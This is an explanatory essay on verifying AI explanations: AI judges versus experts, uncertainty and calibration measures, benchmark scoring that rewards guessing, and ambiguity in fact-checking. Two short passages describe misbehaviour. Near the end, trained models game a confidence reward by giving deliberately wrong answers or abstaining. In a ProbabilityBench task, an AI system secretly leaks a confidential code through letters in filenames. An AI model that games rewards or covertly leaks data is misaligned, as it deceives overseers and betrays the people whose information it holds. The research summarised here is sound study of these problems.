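The program did more good than harm on every set, but it missed about half of the wrong claims in the sets not used for tuning. The paper's abstract gives a detection rate of 80% for hallucinations, while its table of results gives between 0% and 50%. Few of the claims were wrong to begin with, so the extra trust in the other trial may well have been deserved. But a clinician who sees a source beside every claim may stop looking for the errors the program missed.

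In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

They also said whether each source supported the AI's answer. Their opinion of the sources went with very different behaviour, as the table shows.

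| | No source seemed to support the AI | At least one source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong: adopted the AI's answer | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 76.9% (93 of 121) |
| AI wrong, physician right: kept their own answer | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

Sources helped on balance because the AI was usually right when its sources seemed to support it. But when the AI was wrong and a source seemed to support it, most physicians gave up a correct answer. The size of the effect is uncertain because the lower row covers only 48 decisions and the researchers didn't assign supporting sources at random. The experiment still shows that sources can mislead specialists who open them, so clicking on a link is a weaker safeguard than it seems.

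### AI judges as substitutes for experts

An AI judge can grade thousands of explanations in the time an expert takes to grade a few, so developers now use AI judges for most large tests. HealthBench used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with each other. Its macro-F1 was 0.709, while the physicians' ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the topic.

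Matching the experts can be a low standard when experts often disagree with each other. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project to train open medical models, compared AI judges with clinicians on 1,325 pairs of answers, where the task was to pick the better answer or call the two equal. Two clinicians judging the same pair agreed with a kappa of only 0.223. A single clinician agreed with the majority of the others at 0.309, and an open model, Gemma-4-31B, agreed with that majority at 0.361. The model was therefore slightly better than a typical clinician at predicting the majority's choice, which doesn't make it a better judge of medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that similar results elsewhere arise because models are more consistent than people, whose individual judgements include some random variation.

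A more powerful model isn't always a better judge. On the 576 pairs where the clinicians were unanimous, Gemma-4-31B matched them 76.4% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger commercial model, matched them 65.5% of the time. Agreement also varied by criterion. Gemma's kappa was about 0.6 on clinical soundness but only 0.31 on safety, so a model with good average agreement can still be weak on safety, where mistakes do the most harm.

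Using several judges can help because combining their grades cancels some of each judge's quirks. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* compared how five models and three human experts judged whether summaries of cancer research were faithful to the originals. The two panels agreed with a kappa of 0.67, although agreement within each panel was only 0.43 for the people and 0.40 for the models. Combining grades can't remove a bias that all of the models share, and the study used only a small set of summaries.

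One such bias is a preference for longer answers. In *MeditronFO*, two judges slightly preferred longer answers (correlations of 0.13 and 0.14). One newly trained model beat its original version in 75.3% of comparisons overall, but in only 59.5% of the 42 comparisons where the answers had similar lengths. Longer answers may sometimes be better, so a correlation alone doesn't prove bias. To reduce the risk, HealthBench Professional, the 2026 successor to HealthBench, deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000.

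The order of the answers also affects the verdict. Muse-Glimmer-30B, another of the judges, changed its verdict on 11% to 65% of questions when the two answers swapped places, depending on which models it was comparing. The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, once in each order, and call the result a tie if the verdict changes.

Judges can also disagree about which model is better. The table shows how often three newly trained models beat their original versions according to different judges, with ties counting as half a win.

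| Trained model | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | Muse-Glimmer-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 89.1% | 84.5% | 90.1% |
| EuroLLM-22B | 59.0% | 49.8% | 66.7% |
| EuroLLM-9B | 50.5% | 34.2% | 70.7% |

All three judges recognised the large improvement in Apertus-70B, but they disagreed on whether training had harmed EuroLLM-9B, made no difference or helped it a lot. A small difference in a single AI judge's scores is therefore weak evidence of a real change.

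Two other suspected biases are a preference for confident writing and a preference for the judge's own style. Gemini 2.5 Pro's checks of its own solutions, described earlier, are only suggestive evidence of the second. A checker can easily test for both by rewriting an explanation to sound more certain, or by having another model rephrase it, without changing any claim. If the grade changes, the judge is responding to something other than accuracy.

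### Testing a judge on a sample that experts have graded

Before relying on an AI judge, a checker can compare it with experts on a small sample:

1. Draw explanations at random from the kind that the judge will grade, and add extra ones that it rejected, so that the sample contains enough bad explanations.
2. Have at least two experts grade them separately, without seeing the judge's verdicts or the names of the models.
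3. Calculate how well the experts agree, then have another expert settle the disputed cases.
4. Count how many bad explanations the judge accepted and how many good ones it rejected.
5. Look at these rates separately for each subject, and for short and long explanations.
6. Repeat the test when the judge, its instructions or the kind of explanation changes.

The number of bad explanations in the sample matters more than the sample's total size. If 20 of 100 explanations are bad and the judge accepts 6 of those, its true rate of accepting bad explanations could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. With 100 bad explanations and 30 accepted, the range narrows to about 22% to 40%.

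The sample also has to resemble the texts that the judge will grade later. Only 3 of the 1,325 pairs in *MeditronFO* included an answer from the project's own models, so its test of the judges provides little evidence of how well they grade those models' answers, as the paper acknowledges.

*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) is a good example of such a test, although it checked a program with fixed rules rather than an AI judge. Two cancer specialists reviewed 225 of the program's verdicts, from a sample that included correct, partly correct and incorrect answers. They agreed with the program 93.1% of the time. Both specialists reviewed 25 of the same answers and disagreed on three. In all three cases, one called the answer correct, while the other and the program called it partly correct. These disagreements were about the boundary between "correct"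 and "partly correct", so the researchers could settle them by defining "partly correct" more precisely.

### When two judges disagree

*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) shows how often two capable models can disagree. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 separately labelled 800 claims that reviewers had made about research papers, for example that a paper contains no comparison with a certain earlier method. Each claim was labelled as supported, partially supported, not supported or not determined. The models disagreed on 40.0% of the claims when they worked from the authors' replies to the reviewers, and on 42.6% when they worked from the paper itself. A person settled each disagreement without knowing which model had chosen which label, and decided that both models were wrong in 8% to 10% of these disagreements.

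The models disagreed slightly more often on factual claims (41.4%) than on subjective ones (38.2%), so subjective claims were not the main cause of disagreement. The difference may arise because a factual claim can depend on one detail in a long document.

The paper reports that its automated labels matched human consensus on 90.3% of a sample of 300 claims, but this was after a person had settled the disputes. Before that, on the authors' replies, GPT-5-mini's labels matched the final ones for 79.8% of claims and Claude's for 77.0%, even though any label the two models agreed on was counted as correct.

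The choice of evidence changed more labels than the choice of model. The final labels based on the authors' replies match those based on the papers on only 175 of the 800 claims, or 21.9%. Given how often each label occurs, chance would produce about 20.4% agreement, so kappa is close to zero. Much of the disagreement is over claims that the authors took a position on but the papers didn't settle. Anyone who has two judges, human or automated, label the same claims should make sure both see the same evidence.

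Experts are too slow and expensive to grade all the text that AI produces, but they can audit a sample and use it to calibrate a cheaper check. Disagreement between judges shows where to spend an expert's time. In *Peerify*, a person had to look at 320 disputed claims instead of all 800. Checking a random 60 of the 480 undisputed claims as well would show how often the two models make the same mistake, and the person would still review fewer than half of the claims. The audit can also be used to correct the overall score for the judge's errors, by the method in the section on checking claims against sources.

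### When models outperform the available experts

Experts are no longer always better than the models they grade. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that doctors could improve answers from September 2024 models by editing them. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than doctors on HealthBench.

The successor, *HealthBench Professional* (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), made this comparison harder for the models. At least three physicians wrote and revised the criteria for each of its 525 tasks, and the researchers deliberately included many tasks that had been difficult for OpenAI's own models. Physicians in the relevant specialty also wrote answers, with web access and no time limit. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, the physicians scored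 43.7, and GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0.

The product outscored physicians on this test, but its lead varied by task. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) reports scores of 64.1 for the product and 32.1 for physicians on writing and documentation, compared with 51.0 and 42.7 on advice about patient care. On difficult questions from ordinary use, the two were statistically tied. OpenAI built the test, and GPT-5.4 also graded the answers, so a bias toward its own style could have added to the lead.

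The physicians whose answers were judged worse than the model's had also set the standard for judging them. Deciding what an answer should contain, with colleagues and time for revision, is a different task from writing a complete answer alone. Experts can therefore often grade work they couldn't have produced, especially if the task is narrow, such as confirming that an explanation describes a guideline correctly.

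Experts' own writing is a less reliable standard. In the study of cancer research summaries, the two panels rated 88.9% of the content of the models' scientific summaries as faithful, but only 61.6% of the content of plain-language summaries written by human experts. Because the summaries were of different kinds, this doesn't show that models summarise better, but it is a reason to check an expert's reference answer before marking other answers against it.

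Criteria written by experts stop working when the experts are mistaken and the model's explanation is correct. The explanation then loses points for contradicting the criteria, and its score measures agreement with the experts instead of accuracy. In the early 1980s, a panel of physicists who had learned about the Tacoma Narrows Bridge from the standard textbooks would probably have rejected an explanation that denied resonance caused the collapse, and their agreement with each other, measured by kappa, might have been close to 1. Adding graders with the same training would not have helped. An engineer who specialised in wind could have corrected them, as could anyone who compared the vortex frequency with the rate at which the deck twisted.

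## Measuring whether confidence matches accuracy

Language models, like experts, can express high confidence in claims that are wrong. To test for overconfidence, a checker needs a confidence figure for each claim and must check enough claims, usually from many explanations, to compare those figures with how often the claims are true.

### Three ways to get a confidence figure

The easiest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it, but the stated figure is also generated text and can be as wrong as the answer it describes. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that answered a question about the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica and then replied that it was "100% confident", although the answer failed a fact check. In another example, GPT-4o mini named a cookbook by Jamie Feldman, who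 is probably fictional. When asked how confident it was, it apologised and named a second book, which someone else wrote.

A checker can also read the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the answer, and $y_t$ is the $t$-th of its $T$ tokens. The product measures how likely the wording is, which can differ from how likely the answer is to be true. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, point out that "10 cents" and "$0.10" are the same answer in different tokens. A model that is sure of the amount might give each version a probability of 50%. The product also shrinks as the text gets longer. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 99%, has a probability of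 37%.

Some services don't provide token probabilities. The one that Sadi and colleagues used returned empty fields on every call, so they had to judge confidence from the models' wording.

The remaining way, which works with any chatbot, is to ask the same question several times and see how far the answers agree. Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales introduced an early method of this kind, SelfCheckGPT, in 2023. It compares each sentence of an answer with other answers to the same prompt. The idea is that a model will usually repeat a fact it has learned, while invented details will vary between answers.

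### Counting answers by meaning

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, turns this agreement into a number. It has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, with enough randomness for them to differ.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so "10 cents" and "$0.10" count as one.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers are spread.

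$$H = -\sum_{g} p_g \ln p_g$$

$p_g$ is the share of answers in group $g$, and the result is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Suppose that a model explains the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge ten times and blames self-excited twisting seven times, resonance twice and a broken cable once. Then

$$H = -(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

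Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, and ten that all differ have an entropy of 2.30. (Counting answers is a simplification. The original method weights the groups by token probabilities.)

A model with low entropy answers consistently, but it can repeat the same error every time. If the model had given resonance as the cause in all ten answers, the entropy would be 0 and every answer would be wrong. This is a serious risk when a question involves a popular misconception.

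Kalai and colleagues give an example of consistent errors. They asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time, although there is only one. Answers in two groups can't have an entropy above 0.69, so these ten wrong answers would look more reliable than the ten about the bridge, most of which are right. Disagreement was a good warning when they asked the same model for Kalai's birthday and it gave three different dates in three attempts.

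Methods that examine a model's internal state may catch some of the errors that counting misses. In an illustration by Liang and colleagues, a model's answers to a mathematics question agreed on a wrong result, but its internal state was close to a pattern associated with uncertainty. The model had half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. This kind of check also requires access to the model's internals.

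Comparing answers still works fairly well. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, tested 21 methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming. Two methods based on agreement between answers did best overall, though the results depended on the task. Larger models also had lower uncertainty scores. This may be because they were right more often, but a cut-off chosen for a small model could still accept too many wrong answers from a large one.

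### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its claims turn out true as often as its confidence figures imply:

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c$$

Weather forecasts are the usual comparison. If a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days they gave a 70% chance of rain.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model falls short of this. A checker sorts the claims into groups with similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight:

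$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of claims in group $b$, $N$ is the total number of claims, $\text{acc}(b)$ is the share of the group's claims that are true, and $\text{conf}(b)$ is the group's average confidence. Suppose a model makes ten claims with 90% confidence, of which seven are true, and ten with 60% confidence, of which six are true. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the first group and zero in the second. Each group has half the claims, so the ECE is 0.10.

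The Brier score is the average squared difference between each confidence figure $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better, and the calculation doesn't require sorting claims into groups.

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(c_i - y_i)^2 = \frac{7(0.1)^2 + 3(0.9)^2 + 6(0.4)^2 + 4(0.6)^2}{20} = 0.245$$

Now suppose the model assigns 65% confidence to every claim. Since 13 of the 20 claims are true, its ECE is 0. Its Brier score also improves, to 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. But the reader can no longer use the confidence figures to decide which claims to doubt.

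They lack discrimination, which means giving true claims higher confidence than false ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Sadi and colleagues scored hedging on this same 0.5-to-1 scale.

| Confidence figures | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
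| 65% for every claim | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.50 |
| 70% and 60% | 0 | 0.225 | 0.55 |

As the last row shows, correcting the 90% figures to 70%, the share of those claims that were true, lowers the ECE to 0 and leaves the ranking of the claims unchanged. Poor calibration is therefore fairly easy to repair if the correction is based on similar claims. No such adjustment can help with a model that gives every claim 65%, because identical figures don't distinguish true claims from false ones.

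Discrimination isn't enough by itself either. A model that assigns 99% confidence to every true claim and 98% to every false one has a perfect AUROC of 1, but a reader who sees a single claim marked 98% wouldn't guess that it's false.

Models are often somewhat more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, but still overconfident overall. *CalibraRL* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.318 for a model answering questions from retrieved documents. The model's accuracy tended to rise with its confidence but was generally lower than that confidence, and many of its wrong answers had confidence above 80%.

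### Measuring against known probabilities

Small samples can make a calibrated model look badly calibrated. If each of ten claims has a 90% chance of being true, seven or fewer will be true about 7% of the time. So the 20-point gap in the example could be due to chance. A larger sample reduces this problem, but it can't show whether 90% was the right figure for any particular claim, since each claim turns out either true or false.

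Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, got around this by inventing cases with known probabilities. In one of their three tasks, an AI system files reports under random 16-letter names. In half of the cases, it secretly replaces the letter at a certain position with a letter from a confidential code. Suppose an auditor knows only that the code letter is one of eight, and the letter at that position is among them. This always happens when the system is leaking the code, and happens by chance in 8 of 26 cases when it isn't. The probability of a leak is therefore

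$$\frac{1}{1 + 8/26} = \frac{26}{34} \approx 0.76$$

The other tasks are to predict whether a paper will be accepted and whether a company will default on its debts. The models read a short description of each case and can learn from other cases with known outcomes. Dai and colleagues then compare each stated probability $q$ with the exact one, $p$, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{KL} = p \ln \frac{p}{q} + (1-p) \ln \frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

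The KL divergence is zero when the model's probability $q$ equals the true probability $p$, and it penalizes overconfidence heavily. One of the papers in the test has an 86% chance of acceptance. If a model's estimate is 60%, the divergence is 0.16. If its estimate is 99%, the divergence is 0.25, even though 99% is closer to 86%.

In the October 2026 comparison of 16 models, GPT-5.6 Terra gave the most accurate probabilities for paper acceptance, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best on the other two tasks. More expensive models weren't consistently better.

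GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model, got worse at predicting acceptance when it saw more examples. Its average divergence rose from 0.199 with no examples to 0.411 with 50. Based on the paper's figures, predicting the overall acceptance rate of 24.1% for every submission would score about 0.36, so Luna with 50 examples did worse than a constant guess. Its results varied a lot between runs, and the examples helped it on company defaults. Still, a model's calibration on one kind of question is a poor guide to its calibration on another.

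Dai and colleagues also used the benchmark to test the measuring tools. They calculated calibration error within subgroups of cases, using the exact probabilities as if a model had stated them. The true error was zero, but the measured error was above zero at every sample size and shrank as the samples grew. A small measured error therefore doesn't prove that a model is miscalibrated. Running the same calculation on simulated claims with perfectly calibrated confidence figures shows how much error appears by chance.

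ProbabilityBench tests forecasts about short, artificial case descriptions. Explanations are harder to test because they contain many claims, most without a confidence figure.

### Confidence in long explanations

A single confidence figure for a long explanation isn't very useful, since it may be right about a date and wrong about a cause. A checker can instead split many explanations into claims, get a confidence figure for each claim, verify the claims and calculate the same scores as before.

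The verifier's mistakes make high-confidence and low-confidence claims look closer in accuracy than they are, just as they make good and bad explanations look more alike. The model's confidence can therefore look less informative than it is.

The claims in one explanation also tend to be right or wrong together. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) gives the example of Rory Byrne, an engineer who designs racing cars. Llama 3.3 described him as an Irish architect and invented a firm, a landmark tower and two awards for him. All 11 of its claims were false, but they followed from one mistake, so they are much weaker evidence about calibration than 11 errors from separate texts.

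Comparing long answers with each other can miss this kind of mistake. Three of the model's five answers about Byrne supported the claim that he was an Irish architect, because they had all started from the same false premise. IUQ, short for Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification, therefore questions the model about each claim separately:

1. The model writes five answers to the same prompt and splits them into claims.
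2. For each claim, it counts how many of the five answers support it.
3. It turns the claim into as many as three short questions and answers each one several times, without seeing the original text.
4. It estimates how far these new answers contradict the claim and the ones before it.
5. It lowers its confidence in claims that the new answers contradict, and to a lesser extent in the claims that come after them.

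When asked only for Byrne's profession, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. It rated the contradictions at 0.5, 1 and 1, which gave the claim a consistency score of 1 − 2.5/3, or 0.17. The answers to the separate questions showed uncertainty that did not appear in the full biographies.

The table shows each method's average AUROC, which measures how well it separated true claims from false ones, on two sets of long answers. Perplexity is based on token probabilities.

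| Method | Biographies | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.620 | 0.552 |
| Counting the answers that support a claim | 0.833 | 0.723 |
| IUQ | 0.864 | 0.740 |

Most of the improvement over token probabilities comes from counting supporting answers. The extra questions add 0.02 to 0.03 and make IUQ about 47% more expensive than an earlier method that connects claims and answers in a graph. On GPT-4o's biographies, the two methods performed almost equally. The experiment covered 50 people and 50 other topics, and the six models tested are all old now.

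Fan and colleagues measured discrimination, not calibration. A claim with a score of 0.8 is more likely to be true than one with a score of 0.4, but this doesn't mean that 80% of claims scoring 0.8 are true. Someone who wants a probability would first have to check a sample of claims and find what share are true at each score.

### Turning hedges into numbers

The wording of an explanation also expresses confidence, but a checker has to decide how to measure it. Sadi and colleagues sorted answers into three levels: hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified ("likely", "generally") and assertive ("definitely"). They put plain statements in the middle level, so "It was July" and "It was likely July" got the same code. The two raters agreed only moderately at first, with a kappa of 0.498. After rereading the definitions and scoring the answers again, they agreed on every one. That makes the coding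 consistent but doesn't show that readers would perceive the same three levels.

Calculating an AUROC requires only the order of the confidence levels, while measuring calibration requires a probability for each level. One way to estimate these probabilities is to count how often answers with a certain wording are correct. In that study, 36% of hedged answers and about 60% of unhedged ones were correct, so those would be the probabilities for the two kinds of wording.

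Another way is to use the probability a reader would infer from the wording. Suppose a reader takes a hedge to mean 50% and an unhedged statement to mean 95%. The ECE for those answers would be about 0.32. If the reader took an unhedged statement to mean 80%, it would be about 0.19. The models' answers are the same in both cases, so a calibration score for hedges means little unless it comes with the probabilities assigned to the words. (These figures include the questions with a missing detail, so they would probably look better on complete ones.)

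### Why models guess

Some of this overconfidence may come from how developers train and test models. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, pushes the model's token probabilities toward calibration, because a model that consistently gave some kinds of text too much probability could predict better by giving them less. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after further training.

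Calibrated token probabilities don't prevent false statements. A model with no information about someone's birthday could give each of 365 dates the same probability. It would be perfectly calibrated, but any date it wrote would almost certainly be wrong, and the sentence wouldn't indicate any uncertainty. Models are also prone to errors on facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues' theory predicts that the pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

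A model could avoid such errors by saying "I don't know", but under ordinary grading only a guess can earn a point. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a passable answer containing false statements.

Models can rank differently depending on whether they are scored on accuracy or on errors. Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. But o4-mini answered nearly every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

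### The threshold rule

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold $t$ and the penalty for mistakes. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model has a chance $p$ of being right, answering has an average score of

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$, so a model gets the best score by answering only when it is more confident than the threshold.

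| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score if 60% sure | Average score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3, as does the later version in *Nature*.)

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and several national exams have used them. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the test instructions, and using such penalties in the best-known benchmarks instead of leaving them to specialised tests. When the penalty is stated, a model doesn't have to infer how cautious to be, and it can guess freely on one test and abstain on another. Checkers can then compare its answers under different penalties to see whether its behaviour is calibrated, without asking it for probabilities.

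The *Nature* paper tested how scoring affects the value of a simple precaution against errors. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, abstaining when they judged their two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors for all four models, but also reduced the number of right answers. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the precaution, but stated penalties for wrong answers can make it worth adopting.

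There are several objections to the proposal, some of which Kalai and colleagues raise themselves. It grades each answer as right, wrong or "I don't know", which is too coarse for an explanation with one wrong date among twenty correct claims. It treats trivial and dangerous mistakes alike, and it ignores hedging and omitted details, which can also express doubt. It also doesn't cover ambiguous questions, which the next section discusses.

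The threshold also doesn't prevent errors that the model is confident about, because penalties discourage guessing but don't correct false beliefs. If a model is 95% sure of the false claim that resonance destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, it will make that claim at every threshold in the table.

It is also uncertain how much benchmark scoring contributes to the problem. The mathematics shows that ordinary grading rewards guessing, and the experiment shows that a useful precaution can lower accuracy, but neither measures how many of today's errors would disappear if the leading benchmarks changed their rules. The proposal doesn't depend on the answer, because users need tests that can distinguish a model that abstains when uncertain from one that guesses.

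### What has changed since the proposal

In April 2026, Kalai and colleagues found that the vast majority of popular tests still graded answers as either right or wrong. One exception they mention is a "net score" that subtracts a point for each error, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. BrokenArXiv, which asks models to prove false statements, gives partial credit for declining.

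*I-CALM* (2026) puts the payoffs for answering and abstaining in the prompt, so it needs no retraining and works with models whose internals are hidden. Users can also add a confidence threshold to their own questions, but the model may not follow it. When Kalai and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3 to give a person's birthday only if it knew the date, it still gave three wrong dates.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier training method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, failed to teach models to behave differently at different thresholds. The paper introduces a method meant to fix this, so that users can choose the threshold when they ask a question.

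Other researchers train models to state calibrated confidence, but a badly designed reward can teach the models to give wrong answers. Suppose the reward is the negative of the Brier score. A model that gives its best answer, which has a 60% chance of being right, and states 60% confidence earns −0.24 on average. If it instead gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and states 0% confidence, it earns 0, the highest possible reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models do learn to do this, mostly by abstaining on questions where an abstention counted as a wrong answer.

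Deliberately answering wrong is no longer the better strategy if a right answer also earns a point. The honest answer then earns 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 on average, while the deliberately wrong one still earns 0. A model that gets too much credit for abstaining may refuse questions it could have answered, so *CalibraRL* adjusts the reward for "I don't know" according to how often the model gets the same question right when it does answer.

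## What the checks can show when the subject is ambiguous

A subject is ambiguous if a question about it has more than one reasonable reading, or if informed people disagree on the answer after seeing the same evidence. For example, people who agree about everything the Tacoma Narrows Bridge deck did on 7 November 1940 can still disagree about whether it resonated. A checker can't simply compare an explanation of such a subject with a single right answer, but can usually still test much of it.

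### Five kinds of ambiguity

What a good explanation should do about ambiguity depends on where the ambiguity comes from.

| Source of the ambiguity | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The question has several readings | What is the most common type of rock in Earth's crust? | Asking which crust the person means |
| A key word is vague | Did the Tacoma Narrows Bridge resonate? | Agreeing on what the word covers |
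| The evidence conflicts | What started the bridge's twisting? | Better evidence |
| The answer rests on interpretation or values | Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages? | Facts alone won't |
| Nobody yet knows | Is there life outside the solar system? | A discovery |

The question about rock comes from AmbigQA, a collection of questions that can reasonably be answered in different ways. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, explain that mafic rocks are the most common in oceanic crust and granite is the most common in continental crust. The person asking could say which crust they meant. A vague word is harder to clarify because the person may not have a more precise meaning in mind. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* draws the same distinction between missing context and a poorly defined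 concept, such as "stereotype".

"Resonance" is vague in this way. In the textbook sense, it means that an outside force pushes a structure at about its natural frequency. Some people use the word more broadly, for any motion that builds up at a natural frequency, whatever drives it. The twisting of the deck fits only the broad sense, because the deck's own motion created the push. People who use the word in either sense can accept the same equation, with total damping below zero. So the claim that resonance caused the deck to fail is false in the textbook sense but defensible in the broad one.

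The dispute about what started the twisting is about events. Negative damping explains why the twisting grew, but it doesn't by itself explain why a deck that had bounced for months began to twist that morning. One account attributes it to a cable band that slipped at midspan shortly before. In 2015 the mathematicians Gianni Arioli and Filippo Gazzola proposed that the cause lay in the structure itself. Once the bouncing was large enough, they argued, it became unstable and passed its energy to the twisting. They call this "internal resonance", which gives "resonance" another meaning. The simulated critical wind speed discussed earlier also conflicts with reports of the bridge hanging motionless in stronger winds.

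The kinds overlap. Staliūnaitė and her co-authors list the question of whether the Middle Ages were a dark age as a case of conflicting evidence, because the collapse of Roman institutions suggests they were, while the intellectual achievements of the Islamic and Carolingian worlds suggest they weren't. But historians could agree on all of those facts and still disagree about whether to call the period a dark age. The question of whether life exists outside the solar system, by contrast, has one right answer, but nobody knows it, so a confident yes or no from a model is unjustified.

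### Claims that the source doesn't settle

A checker who compares a claim with a source can normally label it supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. In *FECT*, Shin, Matharu and colleagues (2025) found claims that careful people couldn't agree on even with the complete source in front of them. The researchers work mainly at Cresta, a company whose software reads customer-service conversations and explains things such as why a customer chose a certain insurance plan.

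When two annotators labelled such claims without instructions, their kappa was 0.28. The researchers then wrote a procedure that required annotators to split each claim into small parts. Annotators looked for explicit mentions of concrete things, such as the plan and the dentist, and for explicit or implied evidence of descriptions and feelings. They checked separately who did what and why. A claim passed only if every part did. With this procedure, kappa rose to 0.58.

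Most of the remaining disagreements were about claims of sentiment (31) or relations (53). One customer wrote of being "concerned" about a card that hadn't arrived. Some annotators accepted the claim that this customer was frustrated, while others thought it went beyond the text. Another customer was happy with a plan's coverage but also seemed to be moving house, and annotators disagreed about which was the reason for choosing the plan.

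Causal relations like the second example are what make a text an explanation, so it is a bad sign that there were more disputes about relations than about feelings.

Shin and colleagues left the disputed claims out of their 410-claim benchmark, and kappa rose from 0.58 to 0.82. Removing cases on which people disagree will nearly always raise agreement, so 0.58 is a better guide to what the procedure achieved. The benchmark also can't show how well AI judges handle disputed claims, which they would meet in real use. The best judge's F1 of 0.86 applies only to claims that people could agree about. Keeping the disputed claims and labeling them as such would be more useful.

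Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025), in *VISTA*, divide the claims that a source doesn't support into finer groups. VISTA checks a chatbot's side of a conversation claim by claim against a reference document. If it can't verify a claim, it gives one of four reasons:

- The document or an earlier verified claim contradicts it.
- Evidence is missing, though some other source might have it.
- It is out of scope, which usually means that it is personal or a matter of opinion, like the name of someone's favourite painter.
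- The chatbot was saying that it didn't know or declining to answer.

Three linguistics students applied these labels to 888 claims from 227 chatbot turns that earlier projects had labelled. They disagreed with the earlier labels on 60 turns (26.4%). In 52 of those 60 (86.7%), they judged the turn unverifiable where the earlier project had called it verifiable. Of the 52 turns, 34 contained an unsupported or contradicted claim, and the other 18 contained opinions or expressions of doubt.

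The 26.4% figure isn't an error rate for the old labels because, as Lewis and colleagues point out, splitting a turn into claims may make people look harder, and the instructions may have differed. But the 18 turns show why "unverifiable" is too coarse a verdict for a contested subject. If a source supports neither "the wind was 42 miles per hour" nor "the design was reckless", the checker should look for the wind speed in another source. Another source could also show who called the design reckless, but it couldn't settle whether they were right.

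People can make this distinction fairly reliably when asked to. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was 0.83 for the students' labels. GPT-5 gave the same label as the students for 81.5% of claims, but its macro-F1 was only 69.1%, so it did much worse on some labels than on others.

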